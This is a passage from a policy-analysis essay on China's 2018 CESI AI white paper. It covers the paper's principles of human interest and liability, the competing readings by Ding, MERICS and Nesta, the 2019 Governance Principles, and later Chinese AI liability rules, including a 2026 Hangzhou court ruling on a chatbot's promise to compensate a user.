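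Ding and colleagues pay more attention to CESI's discussion of privacy, which they call "thoughtful and at times frank". This seems fair. CESI writes that consent is not enough, and that the law should directly regulate how organisations collect and use data. It also warns of harm if government departments and their staff misuse personal data, which is fairly bold for an institute under a ministry. Ding and colleagues see an unresolved tension, because the public wanted limits on what companies could collect but the government did not want rules strict enough to slow AI down.

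They treat the white paper's ideas as a proposal, not as settled answers. That reading has held up well, since CESI restated neither principle in the main text of its 2021 edition. They miscount the urgent standards, but this does not affect their argument.

### The "right to speak"

Ding and colleagues also argue that China wanted influence over the world's rules for AI. Chinese officials speak of a "right to speak" (话语权), meaning a recognised voice in international bodies. They wanted this partly because China had little say when other countries wrote the rules for the global internet. They also had a financial motive, because technical standards such as those for 5G include patented inventions, and the patent owners collect royalties from everyone who builds the equipment.

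Ding and colleagues concluded that China might be able to shape ethical norms as well as technical ones. The main evidence is the first meeting of SC 42, a committee on AI standards under two international bodies, the ISO and the IEC. At the meeting, held in Beijing in April 2018, a large delegation coordinated by CESI presented the white paper. A CESI official became convener of a study group on computational methods, and a senior director at Huawei chaired the committee. SC 42's parent body also wanted it to cover social issues such as algorithmic bias.

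Their account contains some evidence against this. The American National Standards Institute won a hotly contested election for the committee's secretariat, which guides its work. Ding and colleagues describe the Beijing meeting and the Huawei chairmanship as something of a consolation. The Chinese proposals they mention were about representing neural networks, compressing models and mapping knowledge, not about ethics or liability. A separate study group dealt with trustworthiness.

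SC 42 did take up ethics, as the analysts expected. By 2021 it had published an overview of trustworthiness in AI and was preparing reports on bias and on ethical concerns, according to the 2021 white paper that CSET translated. CESI does not credit China with any of this work, though it was willing to credit China with promoting a new group on "affective computing" (systems that deal with emotions) in another committee. China seems to have gained a role in international AI standard-setting without using it to promote the two principles.

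The argument about China's ambitions has held up better. In 2021 CESI was still recommending that Chinese experts take posts as secretaries and conveners to strengthen the country's right to speak. It also called de facto standards, which spread through use rather than official approval, the "assassin's mace" (a Chinese idiom for a decisive weapon) of industrial competition.

Ding and colleagues also worried that Chinese success would favour government-led technical bodies over independent groups. They noted that the white paper had no contributors like the Partnership on AI or the AI Now Institute, which were leading similar discussions in the United States. More than 50 organisations contributed to the 2021 edition, and again none appears to be a civil society group. Whether this has weakened independent voices outside China is much harder to tell.

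### Ding's earlier report, and Graham Webster

Three months before that analysis, Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, rejected the idea that there was little or no discussion of AI ethics in China. He pointed to a book by Tencent's research institute that discusses the Asilomar principles in detail and calls for "strong regulations".

He also reported that a wide range of Chinese researchers were helping to translate the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*. This makes it more plausible that CESI borrowed from the IEEE, since its drafters may have had easy access to a Chinese version.

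Ding found that other Chinese AI leaders dismissed calls for regulation and "philosophizing". CESI's term "consensus principles" therefore probably overstated agreement in China, even if it fitted the international documents CESI was reading.

Graham Webster, the editor-in-chief of DigiChina, was one of four people who translated the State Council's 2017 plan and then offered three views of it, according to DigiChina's *AI Policy and China*. One view was that the plan was a legacy of central planning and "not a moonshot". Another was that it was a bureaucratic manoeuvre by those who wrote it. Neither view is about the white paper, but the second might also apply to it, because CESI, as the new secretariat of the national AI standards group, had an institutional interest in showing that AI needed standards.

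### Why MERICS distrusts the language

MERICS (2021) counts three principles, leaving out transparency, and reads the white paper as a sign that the government wanted to use standards to govern AI at home and abroad. Its distrust is directed at official ethics language in general, which it thinks European policymakers should treat with "great caution". It has several reasons:

- Familiar words may have unfamiliar meanings. MERICS argues that "human rights" in the 2019 Governance Principles does not imply support for liberal democratic values, and that "societal security" means stability as the Communist Party defines it.
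- The party ranks national security and stability above privacy, transparency and individual rights.
- Data protection rules restrict companies but leave the state almost free to collect data for policing.
- Companies that publish ethical pledges also sell facial recognition to the police.

MERICS thinks that some of the concern for ethics is genuine, and that the party sees no contradiction between it and mass surveillance. On this view, the party can use AI against Uyghurs, whom it treats as a terrorist threat, while trying to keep AI from harming the majority.

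That argument is relevant to CESI's demand that AI's goals should fit the interests and ethics of "most humans". A system that served the majority and persecuted a minority could arguably meet this standard. There is no evidence that the drafters intended this, but someone defending such a system could quote their wording.

CESI's warning about officials misusing data counts somewhat against MERICS's reading, because it shows that CESI was willing to discuss harm by the state. But the warning is brief, and CESI does not propose a specific remedy.

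Better evidence for MERICS's reading came later. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes Chinese AI safety standards, due to take effect that November, that set out what would violate "core socialist values". The standards include tests for awareness that advocating human rights can threaten state power. In 2018, CESI had written that its human-interest principle reflected respect for human rights. The standards came seven years later, so they cannot show what CESI meant then. But they suggest that "human rights" in a Chinese policy document need not mean what it means in the UN treaties that the IEEE cited.

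The same standards support Ding and colleagues' claim that China uses standards much like regulation. Ten of the 17 companies that had signed AI safety commitments the previous December gave input on them. China Media Project infers that the standards are probably a fair guide to what China mainly means by AI safety. If so, a reader who takes 安全 to mean only preventing accidents will miss much of what it covers.

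There is also a less suspicious explanation for the white paper's inconsistencies. In *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, Singer and Sheehan (2025) argue that the competing aims of control and growth have shaped Chinese AI policy since 2017, and that the balance shifts with how China sees its technology and economy. The principle of consistency of rights and responsibilities fits this description well, since it serves control by subjecting algorithms to supervision and growth by letting firms keep their core parameters secret.

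### Nesta's more sympathetic reading

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, published an essay in 2020 by Danit Gal, a technology adviser to a UN panel on digital cooperation. Gal finds more similarities than differences between AI ethics in China and in other countries. This does not surprise her, because AI is much the same technology everywhere and countries offer many of the same public services. She sees the shared concerns as an opportunity for cooperation.

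Gal is also impressed by how practical some of the Chinese documents are. For example, a draft pledge for the AI industry called for ethical reviews and ways of supervising companies, which she considers stronger than usual for ethical principles. She adds that this depended on the pledge coming into being.

Her essay covers three documents from 2019 but not the white paper. The white paper would have strengthened her case for similarity, because so much of its ethics page matches the IEEE's text. It would have given less support to her claim that Chinese principles are practical, because CESI did not propose ethical reviews within companies.

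Gal and MERICS disagree most clearly about "human-machine harmony", a phrase in the 2019 Governance Principles. Gal connects it to Chinese philosophy and considers it a holistic alternative to ethics centred only on humans. MERICS suggests that it may signal an intention to prepare society for more monitoring by AI. This reading is rather speculative, as it relies on combining the phrase with a call for "public opinion guidance" in the 2017 plan. MERICS itself traces other Chinese uses of "harmony" to philosophy. CESI did not use the idea on its ethics page, so the dispute has little bearing on the two principles.

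Shared wording is a reasonable basis for starting a conversation, as Gal hopes, but it gives little reason to assume that both sides would apply the words in the same way, and MERICS has the better argument on that point.

### The 2019 Governance Principles

In June 2019, an expert committee set up by the Ministry of Science and Technology published eight principles for AI. Five of the committee's seven members came from universities and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and two from the companies JD.com and Megvii. MERICS calls the principles the most official statement of China's approach to AI ethics up to 2021. They include several of CESI's themes, arranged differently.

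| Subject | White paper, 2018 | Governance Principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of AI | Human interests | The common well-being of humanity |
| Control | "Safe and controllable" in a recommendation on core technologies | "Safe and controllable" as the fifth principle |
| Transparency | Part of the liability principle | Part of "safe and controllable" |
| Responsibility | Accountability, liability and compensation | "Shared responsibility" and an accountability mechanism |
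| The public's knowledge | How and why AI made a decision | A right to know, and notice of risks and impacts |
| Trade secrets | Firms may protect core parameters | No mention |

The 2019 committee wanted AI systems to become steadily more transparent, explainable, reliable and controllable. This is more about preventing harm, whereas CESI had tied transparency to blame after a decision.

"Shared responsibility" (共担责任) is broader than CESI's liability principle but weaker in one respect, because it does not mention compensation. It calls for clear responsibilities for developers, users and 受用者, which DigiChina translates as "beneficiaries". "Recipients" might be better, since people affected by a decision, such as rejected university applicants, do not always benefit from it. It would also be odd to expect those applicants to share responsibility for the decision.

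Another translation, DigiChina's version of the 2019 text, makes that text look less like the white paper than it is. Its last principle ends with AI always moving in a direction "beneficial to society". The Chinese text from the National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Governance Expert Committee has 有利于人类, or "beneficial to humankind", which is closer to the white paper's human-interest principle.

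### Did the white paper cause any of this?

The resemblance is weak evidence that the committee worked from the white paper. As MERICS notes, the State Council's 2017 plan had already called for accountability and for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI, so both groups could have taken these ideas from there. They also answered to different ministries, CESI to the industry ministry and the committee to the science ministry.

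The writings of the committee and its members also point to the plan. In September 2021 the committee issued ethical norms with six basic requirements, including human well-being, controllability and a stronger sense of responsibility. The opening sentence gives their purpose as carrying out the 2017 plan and elaborating on the 2019 principles, and does not mention the white paper.

*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020) similarly goes straight from the 2017 plan to the 2019 documents when it introduces China's official principles. Huang was a member of the committee.

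The white paper could have influenced later rules in some ways. Peking University and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences contributed to it, and both had people on the committee. People close to CESI also kept working on ethics, since a MERICS timeline includes an *AI Ethical Risks Analysis Report* from the national standardization group, whose secretariat was CESI. But the white paper seems more likely to have been one early expression of ideas already in circulation than the source of later rules.

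### What CESI kept in 2021

The 2021 edition helps show how much CESI itself valued the principles. In the main text, CESI gives the ethical problems of AI one short passage, writing that people are slow to recognise the moral hazards of AI products and that these products are gaining autonomy without robust ethical controls. One of the five recommendations in 2018 was about security, ethics and privacy. None of the five in 2021 is mainly about ethics; they deal with coordination, key standards, pilot projects, de facto standards and international influence.

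CESI did keep ethics as a category of standards, which CSET's translation lists as a separate subdivision next to security and privacy protection. CESI describes ethics standards as involving "traditional morality and legal order". That phrase is vaguer than "human interests" and does not mention human rights, so it gives MERICS a little more reason for caution.

The most concrete development is a planned standard for assessing the risks of AI products, which CESI includes among ten standards to promote in the near future. Its model divides risk into factors such as accountability, transparency, traceability, bias, controllability and people's right to know. An assessor could examine a product using such a list, but not using the sentence about human interests. The standard was still under study in 2021, and a list of factors does not define how much transparency is enough. Even so, the planned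 standard went further than anything on CESI's urgent list in 2018.

### Who is liable now?

CESI's white paper left open which of the parties involved should be responsible for an AI system, but later Chinese rules are more specific. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, which took effect in August 2023, make service providers responsible as producers of online content. A company that offers a chatbot to the public therefore cannot treat the chatbot's output as someone else's speech.

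This responsibility is mainly to regulators and does not by itself entitle a user to compensation. Labelling rules that took effect in September 2025 require providers to identify the service in the metadata of AI-generated files, which makes it easier to trace a harmful file back to a company. Ethics rules from 2026 again call for human well-being, transparency and controllability, and for more ethics standards.

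In a case that became public in January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court rejected a claim by a man who had received wrong information about a university from a chatbot. The chatbot had offered to compensate him if it was wrong, but the court held that a chatbot cannot make a binding promise on its provider's behalf. The court treated the chatbot as a service rather than a product, so the company would be liable only if it was at fault. It found no fault, partly because the company had warned users that answers could be inaccurate.

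The white paper left open who should bear the loss when nobody is at fault. Under the Hangzhou court's approach, the user bears it. A person injured by a self-driving car might have a better chance of compensation, because Chinese law makes manufacturers liable for defective products whether or not they were careless. The woman in CESI's admissions example might have a stronger claim than the man in Hangzhou if she could show that the company knew about the risk of bias and did nothing.

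The ruling fits CESI's reference to fault, but here too the similarity probably has an older cause. Fault was the general basis of civil liability in China long before 2018, so CESI was most likely describing existing law.
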